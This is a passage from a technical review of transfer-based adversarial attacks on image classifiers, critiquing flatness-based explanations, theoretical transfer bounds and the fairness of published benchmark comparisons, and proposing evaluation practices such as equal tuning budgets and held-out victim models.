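In a first test, Ge and colleagues estimated the largest gradient from one random neighbour at each step. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the penalty raised average success on seven unseen models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM. They see this as strong support for the flatness account. But the penalised attack also used a random neighbour and extra gradient information, and either could improve transfer without making the final region flatter.

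The full attack has the same problem, but more severely. The penalty's exact gradient requires second derivatives, which Ge and colleagues approximate with two ordinary gradients, one at a random neighbour and one slightly downhill from it. At the chosen setting the two get equal weight, so each step follows a plain average of 40 gradients from 20 neighbours. In the printed algorithm, the downhill move is only 1.6 levels summed over all 268,000 inputs. The two gradients in each pair would then be practically identical, and the penalty would have almost no effect. The code may use a larger move, but as printed, PGN is hard to distinguish from ordinary averaging over a wide neighbourhood.

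The flatness account also has a logical gap, because Qin and colleagues are concerned with changes to the model, but RAP tests changes to the image. The two are equivalent if the victim's loss is just a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, which isn't guaranteed for a different architecture. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which presents another attack of this kind, acknowledges that the theoretical basis for the link between flatness and transfer remains underexplored. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a bound with one term for flatness and another for the discrepancy between models, so a flat region on the surrogate is not enough if the victim differs too much.

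### Deceptive flatness and the height of the peak

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, by Zhang and colleagues, argues that both RAP and PGN can settle in the wrong place. It separates two kinds of flatness around an adversarial example $x'$. The first, zeroth-order flatness, concerns how far the loss can drop within a radius ξ. First-order flatness concerns the largest gradient within that radius:

$$\Psi_0(x') = \max_{x'' \in \mathcal{B}_\xi(x')} \left[J(x', y) - J(x'', y)\right], \qquad \Psi_1(x') = \xi \max_{x'' \in \mathcal{B}_\xi(x')} \|\nabla J(x'', y)\|_2$$

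A smaller drop in loss or a smaller gradient indicates a flatter region. According to the paper, RAP controls the drop in loss but may miss truly flat regions when its search radius or steps are too small. PGN controls the gradient but can stop in a small area where the loss is nearly constant but changes sharply nearby, which the paper calls deceptive flatness. The paper proposes penalising a weighted sum of the two measures.

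The two measures are less independent than this suggests. If the neighbourhood is a ball in ordinary (L2) distance, the loss cannot drop by more than the radius times the largest gradient, so $\Psi_0 \le \Psi_1$. Making $\Psi_1$ small therefore rules out a steep drop within that radius. Deceptive flatness could still arise if the steep part lay outside the radius, or if the attack estimated the largest gradient from a few random points and missed it. Letting every pixel value vary separately by up to ξ also loosens the bound, by a factor of about 518 for a 299-by-299 colour image. A wider radius or more samples might therefore help, as well as the combined penalty.

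One of the paper's supporting experiments compares seven unseen models under MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, and more attacks succeed where the victim's loss on the correct class is higher. This experiment does not test flatness, and its result is nearly true by definition, since a model that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a low probability.

Niu and colleagues raise a different objection, that seeking flatter regions can lead an attack to lower loss. They call finding high loss exploitation and finding broad regions exploration. In their plots of the surrogate's loss, MI-FGSM reaches high but narrow peaks, random sampling reaches broader ones, and PGN reaches still flatter regions where the maximum is lower. Their own attack, GGS, ends in broad regions with high loss.

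This account explains why widening the sampling radius helps only up to a point. A wide average is less sensitive to the surrogate's details, but it also blurs the direction that raises the loss. GGS's 16-point lead over random sampling also fits the account, because both attacks compute the same number of gradients, but it does not prove that peak height is the cause. A more direct test would measure height and flatness for every adversarial example and check whether each separately predicts success on the victim models.

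### What the theory covers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the victim's loss and approximate it as linear around the clean image. Write $g$ for the victim's gradient there and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's. For a perturbation of L2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by

$$\Delta J = \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos(\hat g, g)$$

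With full access to the victim, the attacker could raise the loss by $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. The cosine, or gradient alignment, is the fraction of this increase that survives the transfer. For the usual limit on each pixel, the sign step gives

$$\Delta J = \epsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i$$

Transfer here depends on how often the two models' gradients agree in sign, weighted by the size of the victim's gradient at each input value. If they agree on values that carry 55% of the victim's total gradient magnitude, the attack produces 10% of the possible increase in the victim's loss.

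Demontis and colleagues add a third factor to gradient size and alignment, the variance of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is retrained on a new sample of data. When variance is high, the peaks of the loss move between training runs, so an example at one of them may fail on another model. Variance gives the overfitting explanation an independent measure that it otherwise lacks. In experiments with digits, Android malware and faces, they found that simpler, more strongly regularised models usually vary less and make better surrogates.

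Jiang and Chen's results with image classifiers show how improving one of these factors can worsen another. Light adversarial training, which steadies the surrogate's gradient, greatly improved transfer to Swin, but the strongest training removed almost all of that gain. This is possibly because a strongly trained surrogate responds to different features than an ordinary victim does, which would reduce alignment.

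A linear approximation of the loss cannot predict the best iteration count T or step size α, because a linear loss has the same gradient everywhere. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM would then all produce the same image if their steps add up to the budget. The settings matter only because the real loss is curved. The experiments do not identify the best values either, because the attack searches at every step for the step length that raises the surrogate's loss most, and it stops when the loss no longer improves, typically after about a hundred steps.

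Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, include curvature by assuming that both models are β-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Their aim is defensive, to train groups of models that do not share weaknesses. For a targeted attack that fails on the surrogate $F$ with probability at most $a$, they bound the probability that it succeeds on both $F$ and the victim $G$:

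$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1 - a) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1 + a) + c_F(1 - a)}{c_G + \epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1 - a)}{c_G + \epsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

Here ε is an L2 budget, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on clean images, and $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine similarity between their gradients on any input. The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ depend on each model's losses, gradients and smoothness. The bound rises with gradient similarity, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues.

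However, the bound's numerical value is of little use. Suppose the surrogate and victim are the same model, so every successful attack transfers. Then $c_F$ is at least as large as $c_G$ by definition. If $c_G + \epsilon$ is positive, the third term is at least $1 - a$, which cancels the first, so the bound is zero or less and guarantees nothing even in this easiest case.

The paper's upper bound shows that adversarial examples transfer poorly between smooth models with dissimilar gradients, but it holds only for small perturbation budgets. When the gradients' highest similarity is zero or more, the bound's condition implies that no permitted perturbation can reduce the target-class loss by more than about 59% of its smallest initial value. Successful targeted attacks generally need a much larger reduction.

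Both bounds describe the attack only by its budget and, in the lower bound, its failure rate on the surrogate. They therefore cannot distinguish I-FGSM from MI-FGSM when both attacks have the same budget and always fool the surrogate, although MI-FGSM transfers far better. To predict the best T or α, a theory would have to include the attack's path and how the surrogate's and victim's gradients diverge along it.

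### Open questions about step size

In *Bag of Tricks*, Zhang and colleagues note that there is little theory on the optimisation side of transfer, and they ask two questions about step size. The first, based on research showing that large learning rates favour broad minima in training, is whether larger steps lead to flatter optima, and whether this would tighten the lower bound on transfer or loosen the upper one. The second is how step size affects a transfer bound within the PAC-Bayes framework, a family of methods for bounding error on unseen data. Some PAC-Bayes bounds for training already depend on the learning rate, and a similar result for attacks could show which step schedule to use, a problem they leave open.

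Step size relates to flatness differently in sign-based attacks than in ordinary gradient descent. In gradient descent on a curve $\tfrac{1}{2}hz^2$ with learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies $z$ by $1 - \eta h$. The steps diverge when the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, so gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle in a sharp minimum. A sign step always has length $\alpha$, so once $z$ is within $\alpha$ of the minimum, it jumps back and forth across the minimum however sharp or flat the curve is.

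A larger α may still favour broad regions, but because of their width instead of their curvature. An attack with steps of 3.2 levels cannot stay on a peak much narrower than that, while one with steps of 0.8 levels may be able to. Ten steps may also be too few for the attack to settle anywhere, so a theory based on where long runs end up might not explain the default recipe.

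## How reported comparisons mislead

No theory predicts the best settings, so researchers who compare attacks choose their own settings, rival attacks and victim models. Each choice can change a result by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the improvement a paper claims.

### Baselines at default settings

The default and best success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on VGG-16 support four different claims about how much momentum helps:

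| I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Success rates (%) | Lead of MI-FGSM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | default | 36.1 / 55.6 | 19.5 |
| default | best | 36.1 / 56.7 | 20.6 |
| best | default | 51.6 / 55.6 | 4.0 |
| best | best | 51.6 / 56.7 | 5.1 |

MI-FGSM outperforms the baseline in every comparison, but about three quarters of its lead disappears when both attacks use their best settings. The second row, which gives the largest lead, corresponds to the practice of tuning one's own attack while copying the baseline's settings from an earlier paper.

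When two attacks are close, tuning only one can reverse their order. GIMI-FGSM beats PI-FGSM by 60.7% to 60.2% when both use default settings and by 61.7% to 61.0% when both use their best settings, but tuned PI-FGSM beats default GIMI-FGSM by 61.0% to 60.7%. Tuning both attacks can also widen the gap between them. VMI-FGSM leads MI-FGSM by 13.9 points at default settings and by 17.1 points at the best ones.

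The same problem affects one of the paper's own techniques. Zhang and colleagues report that dual examples, which supply gradients from noisy copies of the image, improve I-FGSM by 26.8 points. This is the gap between their best result with several copies, 62.9%, and I-FGSM at its default settings. The gain over tuned I-FGSM is 11.3 points, and using several copies also requires computing extra gradients. With one copy, the best result is 50.6%, slightly below tuned I-FGSM. Dual examples might also improve with a different number of steps, so the comparisons with tuned I-FGSM may understate their benefit.

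### Gains credited to the wrong cause

The test on Google's Vision API separates the effect of tuning from that of new techniques, which few comparisons do. Five attacks averaged 23.6% at default settings. Tuning alone added 11.6 points, and the new techniques added another 10.8, for a total of 46.0%. Comparing only the first and last figures would credit the new techniques with the whole 22.4-point gain, although tuning produced slightly more than half of it.

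Each average covers five attacks with 100 images each, so its standard error is about two points if the outcomes are independent. Both gains are probably real, but the data cannot show which is larger. The 11.6 points may overstate what an ordinary attacker would gain, because Zhang and colleagues do not say which data they used to choose the tuned settings. Some of the gain came from extra computation, since tuned VMI-FGSM takes about 512 gradient evaluations instead of 210.

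In a second test on the same service, Zhang and colleagues applied their techniques to six attacks, using a pool of eight surrogates. The average success rate rose from 67.2% to 85.3%, and VMI-FGSM's rose from 73% to 100%. The test had no tuning-only stage, so it does not show how much of the gain would have come from tuning alone.

The paper's results on five defences raise a further doubt. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from the full combined attack and removed its seven techniques one after another. The attack that remained should perform like plain VMI-FGSM, but it did much better:

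| Defence | Plain VMI-FGSM (%) | All seven techniques removed (%) | Full attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 90.9 | 98.6 |
| Fast adversarial training | 36.1 | 43.4 | 60.8 |
| HGD (removes noise from the image) | 84.9 | 95.8 | 99.8 |
| Randomised smoothing | 28.2 | 37.2 | 55.3 |
| NRP (also cleans the image) | 70.4 | 79.8 | 88.2 |
| Average | 58.9 | 69.4 | 80.5 |

The full attack beats plain VMI-FGSM by 21.6 points on average, but the seven techniques account for only 11.1 points. The paper does not explain the other 10.5. Even without the seven techniques, the attack may still have used more surrogates than plain VMI-FGSM, or an ordinary input transformation that plain VMI-FGSM lacked.

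### What published papers compared

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, checked how the original papers on 23 attacks had made their comparisons. They sorted the attacks into five categories by how they work and looked for direct comparisons between a new attack and an older one. Eight of the 23 papers contain none, including those on MI-FGSM, variance tuning and Admix. Thirteen contain none within the attack's own category. Only a few of these attacks were the first of their kind and had no close rival.

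Many papers compare a combination of two methods with one of them alone. The original Admix paper, for example, compares Admix plus SIM with SIM, which averages gradients over darkened copies of the image. If the combination transfers better, that shows that adding Admix to SIM helps, but not that Admix is better than SIM. Part of the gain may also come from the additional copies that the combination uses.

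Even direct comparisons are often unequal. Admix, SIM and variance tuning use several copies of the image by default, while DI and TIM use one. When Zhao and colleagues gave all five the same number of copies, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the methods ranked almost in order of publication, oldest first. DI, one of the two earliest, always came first, TIM was often second, and Admix, the latest, did very poorly.

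With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives a different order. Averaged over the twelve unseen models, Admix succeeded 53.0% of the time and DI, with one copy, 45.6%. The models differ between the two studies, so the number of copies may not be the only reason. But in the same benchmark, DEM, a version of DI that averages gradients over several resized images, did better than Admix, at 65.5%.

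Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of images it produces. They measured variety as the average change a transformation causes in the model's highest logit, which was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TIM and −0.035 for Admix. They took Admix's negative value to mean that it produced the least variety. But positive and negative changes can average to near zero even when each change is large, and Admix's average change was larger in size than TIM's. The ranking of the methods when each uses the same number of copies is better supported than this explanation.

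Comparing attacks at a single step count can also mislead, because their ranking can change with the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues ran MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and a variant of NI-FGSM that looks ahead along only the latest gradient instead of the accumulated one, each for up to 100 steps. They call the variant PI, a name that other papers use for the patch-wise attack. Transfer levelled off within ten steps for all three attacks, and longer runs sometimes reduced it. NI-FGSM transferred better than the variant only at the beginning, so a comparison stopped after a few steps would rank the two in the opposite order from a longer one.

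Attacks with the same limit per pixel can also differ in how visibly they change an image. Zhao and colleagues found large differences between such attacks on five measures of visibility, and found that all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD. An attack might therefore do better in a comparison partly because it changes the image more. The evidence on this is mixed, since *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found little correlation between the L2 size of a perturbation and how well it transfers.

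### Missing rivals

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues lists 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM. Ten of them, including AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), have a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM's 52.7%.

Some of the ten, such as AdaMSI-FGM, compute far fewer gradients than VMI-FGSM, so they would be expected to lose to it. AI-FGTM, I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM are more troubling because they also fall short of MI-FGSM. However, the benchmark's shared settings, ten steps of 1.6 levels, may not suit these three attacks.

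Authors can also compare their attack with one of a different kind. Attacks that transform the input often do better than attacks that only change how the gradient is used, and Wang and colleagues note that several papers compare a new attack of the first kind with attacks of the second. US-MM, which rescales the image and mixes in parts of others, averages 63.9% in the benchmark. That is 25.6 points above MI-FGSM, which only changes how the gradient is used, but 4.2 points below DEM, an older input-transforming attack. Seven of the fifteen input-transforming attacks listed after DEM score lower than it does.

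### Averages that include the surrogate

The averages in the benchmark cover 13 models, one of which is the surrogate. Suppose one attack leads another by an average of $d_v$ points on $n$ unseen models and by $d_s$ points on the surrogate. The published lead is then

$$D = \frac{n\, d_v + d_s}{n + 1}$$

On the twelve unseen models, FGSM's success rates add up to 344.2 and I-FGSM's to 259.9. FGSM's average lead is therefore 84.3/12, or 7.0 points. On the surrogate it is 49.2 − 99.6, or −50.4 points. The published lead combines the two:

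$$D = \frac{84.3 - 50.4}{13} = 2.6$$

The distortion grows as the number of victims falls. With the same average lead but seven victims or fewer, I-FGSM would score higher. With three victims, the number of unseen networks in several early tables, it would score 7.3 points higher despite transferring 7.0 points worse.

Including the surrogate also changes the order of attacks in the benchmark as published. In each of these pairs, the first attack has the higher published average, but the second does better on unseen models:

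| Attacks compared | Published averages (%) | Averages on unseen models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGS²M / FGSM | 31.4 / 30.3 | 25.7 / 28.7 |
| VA-I-FGSM / FGSM | 32.3 / 30.3 | 26.7 / 28.7 |
| SU / IDAA (targeted) | 10.8 / 8.7 | 3.4 / 6.6 |
| CWA / LGV (several surrogates) | 59.7 / 58.8 | 43.2 / 44.4 |

SU optimises the perturbation on the whole image and on random crops, while IDAA mixes regions of altered images. SU looks better because it succeeds on the surrogate every time, whereas IDAA does so only 34.3% of the time. CWA looks for weaknesses that several surrogates share, and LGV trains a surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the models it passes through. In the benchmark's table for such attacks, four of the 13 models are surrogates, so nearly a third of each average does not measure transfer.

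Wang and colleagues also claim, without support from their averages, that targeted attacks on a network's intermediate layers consistently transfer better than attacks on its final logits. Of the three intermediate-layer attacks they cite, only CFM beats the logit attack's average of 14.8%. Po+Trip and FFT average 11.6% and 13.3%. When the surrogate is excluded from the averages, they fall further behind, at about 4% and 6% compared with the logit attack's 11%.

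Readers cannot always tell whether an average includes the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues list seven models, including VGG-16, but say that they tested examples made with VGG-16 on "the other seven models". If their average includes VGG-16 and both attacks almost always fooled it, MI-FGSM's lead of 19.5 points at default settings would be about 22.8 points on the six unseen models.

### Which victims a table contains

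Most early papers tested transfer between convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues tested twelve attacks on 18 models of four types. In addition to convolutional networks and vision transformers, they included spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which look at a small version of the image first and examine details only if they are unsure. Averaging their results by type, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, gives these success rates in per cent:

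| Victims | LinBP | SGM | TIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional networks | 80.0 | 70.8 | 28.8 | 34.0 |
| 7 vision transformers | 11.4 | 16.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 spiking networks | 82.9 | 68.7 | 48.1 | 45.4 |
| 3 dynamic networks | 23.3 | 23.6 | 26.0 | 8.4 |

LinBP and SGM both change how gradients flow back through the surrogate. LinBP skips the nonlinear layers, and SGM gives more weight to the shortcuts between layers. LinBP has a higher success rate on every convolutional network, by 9 points on average, but SGM has a higher rate on every transformer, so a paper could support either ranking by its choice of victims. Success rates on transformers are so low that including them in an overall average has little effect on which attack ranks higher.

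TIM succeeds less often than PGD on the convolutional networks but three times as often on the dynamic ones, where it beats even LinBP and SGM. Its lead over LinBP and SGM depends on the setting Yu and colleagues used for the dynamic networks, at which most attacks other than TIM transferred worst.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TIM and MI-FGSM have nearly equal averages, 38.8% and 38.3%, but which attack is better depends on the victim. TIM is 6.2 points better than MI-FGSM on the five defences and 4.3 points worse on the four transformers.

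How a paper counts successes can also affect the comparison. Yu and colleagues consider only the images that fooled the surrogate and report the share of these that also fooled the victim. On VGG-16, this gives 66.3% for IR, an attack that penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, and 62.0% for MI-FGSM. But IR fooled the surrogate on only 92.8% of images, compared with almost 100% for MI-FGSM. As a share of all images, IR fooled both models on 61.6% and MI-FGSM on 61.9%. IR may also have fooled VGG-16 on some images that did not fool the surrogate, so its lead on all images could be from about zero to seven points.

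Two benchmarks can disagree even when they use the same surrogate architecture and victim. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, Wang and colleagues found that VMI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 12.9 points, while Yu and colleagues found that it trailed by 5.1 points. In Yu and colleagues' tests, VMI-FGSM also trailed MI-FGSM on almost every other victim. With ViT as the surrogate, it fooled the surrogate itself only 95.1% of the time, compared with 100% for MI-FGSM. This suggests that Yu and colleagues used unfavourable settings for VMI-FGSM, though differences in images, weights and scoring could also contribute to the disagreement.

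### Weights, saved images and the victim's training

Two papers that name ResNet-50 as a surrogate or victim may have used different networks, because torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks, has released newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. Wang and colleagues note that the newer weights are more robust than the old ones but do not measure how much this changes transfer.

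The benchmark shows that the surrogate's weights can have a large effect. DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely, then attacks the fine-tuned model. Its published average is 86.4%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary weights. DRA changes the weights deliberately to help the attack, so an ordinary update to the weights should have a smaller effect. Readers still cannot attribute a difference between two published attacks to their algorithms unless they know the surrogates had the same weights.

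Some authors also test adversarial images without first saving them as files. An attack computes fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. If an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 112.8, rounding stores 113, while code that drops the fraction stores 112. Rounding changes a pixel by at most half a level, which is small compared with a budget of 16 but is an eighth of a budget of 4.

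Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPEG before testing them. PNG keeps the rounded pixel values exactly, but JPEG discards fine detail and may remove part of the perturbation. Researchers even use JPEG compression as a defence, so saving the images as JPEG in effect gives every victim model some protection.

The victim's training settings can also change the results. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, varying the learning rate and other settings. Lower learning rates increased robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. The effect was the opposite for attacks that query the victim, where higher learning rates increased robustness by up to 28%. Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect may be smaller.

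Their explanation is that a low learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss curves more sharply around each image. Its gradients then agree less with the surrogate's, so a perturbation made on the surrogate is less likely to work. The same curvature can help an attacker who queries the model, because a smaller change may be enough to alter its prediction. They support the claim about transfer with an upper bound that falls as the victim's curvature rises. The bound holds only for small perturbations, like earlier bounds of this kind, and a lower upper bound does not guarantee less transfer, so the experiments are better evidence.

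If a paper tests all its attacks on the same victim, a learning rate that makes the victim harder to attack overall does not by itself favour one attack. It may still change the ranking if some attacks work better than others under sharp curvature. The larger risk is in comparing success rates across papers, or in crediting a defence with robustness that came from a lower learning rate.

### Defences that look strong against default attacks

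*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models with stronger defences than earlier papers had used. LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the victim model was defended with a form of adversarial training published in 2020. Djilani and colleagues conclude that simple adversarial training is enough to stop most advanced black-box attacks.

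An attack counts as successful only if it changes the victim's prediction. The low success rate is good evidence that LGV, as tested, rarely fools this victim. It is much weaker evidence that the victim is robust, because the test gives only a lower limit on how often the model can be fooled. An attack that failed might have worked with another surrogate or other settings.

Results for BASES, a hybrid attack that uses the victim's answers to adjust the weight of each surrogate, show how much the choice of surrogate matters. Against the most robust models, its success rate rose from 1.26% with standard surrogates to 12.55% with recent robust ones. Testing only with standard surrogates would have underestimated its success rate against these models by a factor of about ten. Across all attacks and victims, robust surrogates raised success by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

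Default settings create a similar risk, because researchers chose most of them by testing on victims with standard training. VMI-FGSM's default sampling radius, for example, suits those victims but is probably too small for adversarially trained ones. A defence tested only at the defaults may therefore look stronger than it is.

A ranking of attacks at the usual budget of 16/255 does not reliably predict which attack will test a defence hardest at 4/255, the budget Djilani and colleagues used. Yu and colleagues found that the ranking changes with the budget, and that examples made with IR transferred better to convolutional networks at 16/255 than at 32/255. The default settings are also ambiguous at 4/255. An attacker who keeps the usual step of 1.6 levels can reach the edge of the budget in three steps, while one who follows the ε/T rule takes ten steps of 0.4 levels.

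Testing a defence against a single attack can make it look much more robust than it is. One example is DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. Zhao and colleagues found it vulnerable to transfer attacks with smooth perturbations, despite its reported strength against white-box attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM succeeds against DiffPure 13.3% of the time, and TIM, which smooths the gradient, succeeds 32.3% of the time. OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, succeeds 88.9% of the time with the same surrogate and budget.

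## How to compare attacks fairly

Researchers have built benchmarks that run many attacks in one codebase on the same images and victim models, to avoid comparisons that use unequal settings or leave out competing attacks. Each benchmark gives all attacks the same perturbation budget. Some also use the same iteration count T for every attack, while others adjust T for each type of attack.

### What the benchmarks fix and what they leave free

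*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, which covers more than 30 attacks and 25 models. The table compares TA-Bench's main choices with those of three other evaluations.

| Evaluation | Images | Budget ε | Steps | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 8/255 | 100 steps of 1/255 | 9 per surrogate, then 15 others |
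| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 | 16/255 | 10 for momentum attacks, 50 for other iterative ones | 4 undefended, 9 defended |
| Yu and colleagues | 5,000 | 16/255 | 40 steps of 2/255 for PGD | 18, including the surrogate |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 16/255 | 10 steps of 1.6/255, or 300 for targeted attacks | 13, including the surrogate |

Li and colleagues fix the number of iterations T and the step size α, but tune each attack's other settings separately for each surrogate. Wang and colleagues also fix T and α, and publish the other settings with their code. Zhao and colleagues choose T for each kind of attack after plotting success against T.

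These choices make results from different benchmarks hard to compare. In TA-Bench, the steps add up to 12.5 times the budget, while in the untargeted benchmark by Wang and colleagues they equal the budget. I-FGSM fooled unseen models only 8.4% of the time in TA-Bench. The small budget explains some of this, but running 100 steps probably also lowered the success rate, since I-FGSM's transfer usually declines within ten.

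*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the victim. Its code divides a transfer attack into four parts: transforming the image, computing the gradient, choosing a direction and updating the image. A researcher can replace one part and keep the rest, so any change in success comes from that part. SIA, which transforms blocks of the image separately, ranks first among untargeted transfer attacks on the benchmark's leaderboard. But the leaderboard covers only attacks published up to 2023, and several later ones beat SIA in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

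BlackboxBench also defines transfer differently, as a change in the victim's prediction. This avoids crediting the attack when the victim predicts the same wrong class before and after it. But a change from a wrong class to another wrong class, or to the correct one, counts as a success. Testing only images that the victim classifies correctly before the attack removes both problems.

Yu and colleagues propose three ways to summarise results across their 18 models. The first combines the models' outputs and counts how often the combined prediction is wrong. The second gives the average number of models that an adversarial example fools, and the third counts only examples that fool all 18. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the results are:

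| Attack | Combined model fooled (%) | Average number of models fooled | All 18 fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | 21.62 | 7.74 | 1.22 |
| DI | 14.24 | 7.01 | 0.68 |
| LinBP | 13.44 | 8.29 | 0.52 |
| MI-FGSM | 8.60 | 6.51 | 0.38 |
| PGD | 2.68 | 4.22 | 0.10 |

LinBP fools the most models on average, but SGM leads on the other two measures. The average number of models fooled adds little to the average success rate, because it is roughly the sum of the separate success rates. For LinBP, these rates add up to 8.21 models with the surrogate and 7.21 without it, so the published average of 8.29 must include the surrogate.

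The count of examples that fool every model adds information because it depends on whether the same images fool different victims. But the victim that is hardest to fool limits this count. LinBP fools the largest vision transformer with only 2.74% of its examples, so at most 2.74% can fool all 18 models. The actual figure is 0.52%, or 26 of 5,000 images.

The combined model is less clearly defined, because Yu and colleagues describe averaging logits in one place and probabilities in another. Logits have no upper limit, so one model with very large logits can outweigh the others, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Anyone who uses this measure should state which average they took.

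### Equal settings or equal tuning

Giving every attack the same T and α takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and prevents authors from tuning only their own attack. However, it favours attacks that work best at those values, as MI-FGSM does at the usual ten steps. Attacks with the same T can also differ in compute, because some calculate many gradients per step and others calculate one.

Tuning each attack avoids favouring one set of values, but the comparison is fair only if every attack gets the same number of trials. Someone who tries 200 settings for a new attack and five for an old one will probably get better results from the new attack, even if both could do equally well.

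The tuning must also use different images from the final test, because the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings each have a true success rate of 50%. On 500 tuning images, the standard error of each measured rate is about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 4 points above its true rate on average. Testing every setting on the same images correlates their errors and so reduces this bias, but removing it requires new images.

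A fair comparison needs new victim models as well as new images, because the chosen settings may suit the particular networks they were tuned on. Li and colleagues tuned on 500 separate images and ten models, then added 15 victims not used in the tuning. Most of their conclusions held, but the best combination of attack and surrogate changed. An attack designed for vision transformers led LinBP by only 0.2 points on the original models, while LinBP was ahead on the new ones.

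Results at default and tuned settings are both useful. The default result shows what someone can expect from running the published attack unchanged. The tuned result is better for deciding which algorithm is stronger. It is also better for testing a defence, because a real attacker can change the settings.

### Set the rules and split the data

A fair comparison starts with the perturbation budget, because changing it can change how the attacks rank. Zheng and colleagues found that several attacks on a network's internal features need larger budgets to keep their strong performance. Researchers who test two budgets should tune every attack separately for each.

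The threat model should also specify what the attacker knows. In TA-Bench, the attacker knows the victim's training data but not its architecture, weights or image preprocessing. Zhao and colleagues also use surrogates and victims trained on the same public dataset. Success under this assumption does not show how well an attack would transfer to a commercial service trained on private data.

The comparison then needs separate tuning and test sets for both images and victims. The two groups of victims should have different architectures, because tuning on one ResNet reveals much about which settings work on another. For a ResNet-50 surrogate, the tuning victims might be a DenseNet, a DeiT transformer and an adversarially trained network. The test victims could be Inception v3, Swin, a network with a different form of adversarial training and a defence that cleans the image. If the paper makes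 claims about defences, both groups should include defended models, since the best sampling radius for VMI-FGSM depends on how the victim was trained.

### Give each attack the same search

Before tuning starts, the researchers should publish the range of values they will try for each attack. They can then give every attack, say, 20 trials on the tuning images, including one at the attack's published default. In the test, they run each attack at the setting that had the highest average success on the victim models used for tuning.

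The same number of tuning trials takes more computation for some attacks than for others. With 500 images and ten steps, 20 trials take 100,000 gradient evaluations for MI-FGSM and 2.1 million for VMI-FGSM. Limiting VMI-FGSM to 100,000 evaluations would leave it with about one trial, too few to compare different settings. It is better to give both attacks the same number of trials and report the computation separately.

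An attack with many settings will still be at a disadvantage. Twenty trials can cover 20 values of one setting, but only about four values for each of two settings. This disadvantage is partly fair, because a real attacker would also need more trials. Reporting the best result after 1, 5 and 20 trials would show how much an attack depends on tuning.

### Plot success against steps and against cost

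Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer success against the number of iterations. A second curve, against gradient evaluations, shows how much computation that success takes. If an attack takes $T$ steps, computes $k$ gradients per step and uses $s$ more to prepare its starting momentum, the total is

$$G = kT + s$$

The curves should use the test images, but the main result should use the value of T chosen during tuning, because picking the highest point on the test curve would be tuning on the test set.

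Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation each attack uses, although their tables list only success rates. On the twelve unseen models in their benchmark, EMI-FGSM succeeds 50.9% of the time on average and VMI-FGSM 48.8%, even though EMI-FGSM needs only about half as many gradient evaluations. This ranking depends on the models, since VMI-FGSM did better when Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16 as the surrogate.

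A comparison that gives each attack the same number of gradient computations should also put those gradients to good use. Running MI-FGSM for 210 steps to match VMI-FGSM would be a poor test, because extra steps stop helping MI-FGSM early on. A stronger baseline takes ten steps and averages 21 gradients from noisy copies of the image at each step.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of control for three methods that average gradients over altered inputs: variance tuning, IR and TAIG, which takes gradients along a path towards the image. Each control used the same kind of alteration and the same number of gradient evaluations per step as the method it matched, but left out the method's proposed mechanism. All three controls transferred better than the original methods. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit may come from altering inputs and averaging gradients, not from the proposed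 mechanisms.

### Compare within a kind before combining kinds

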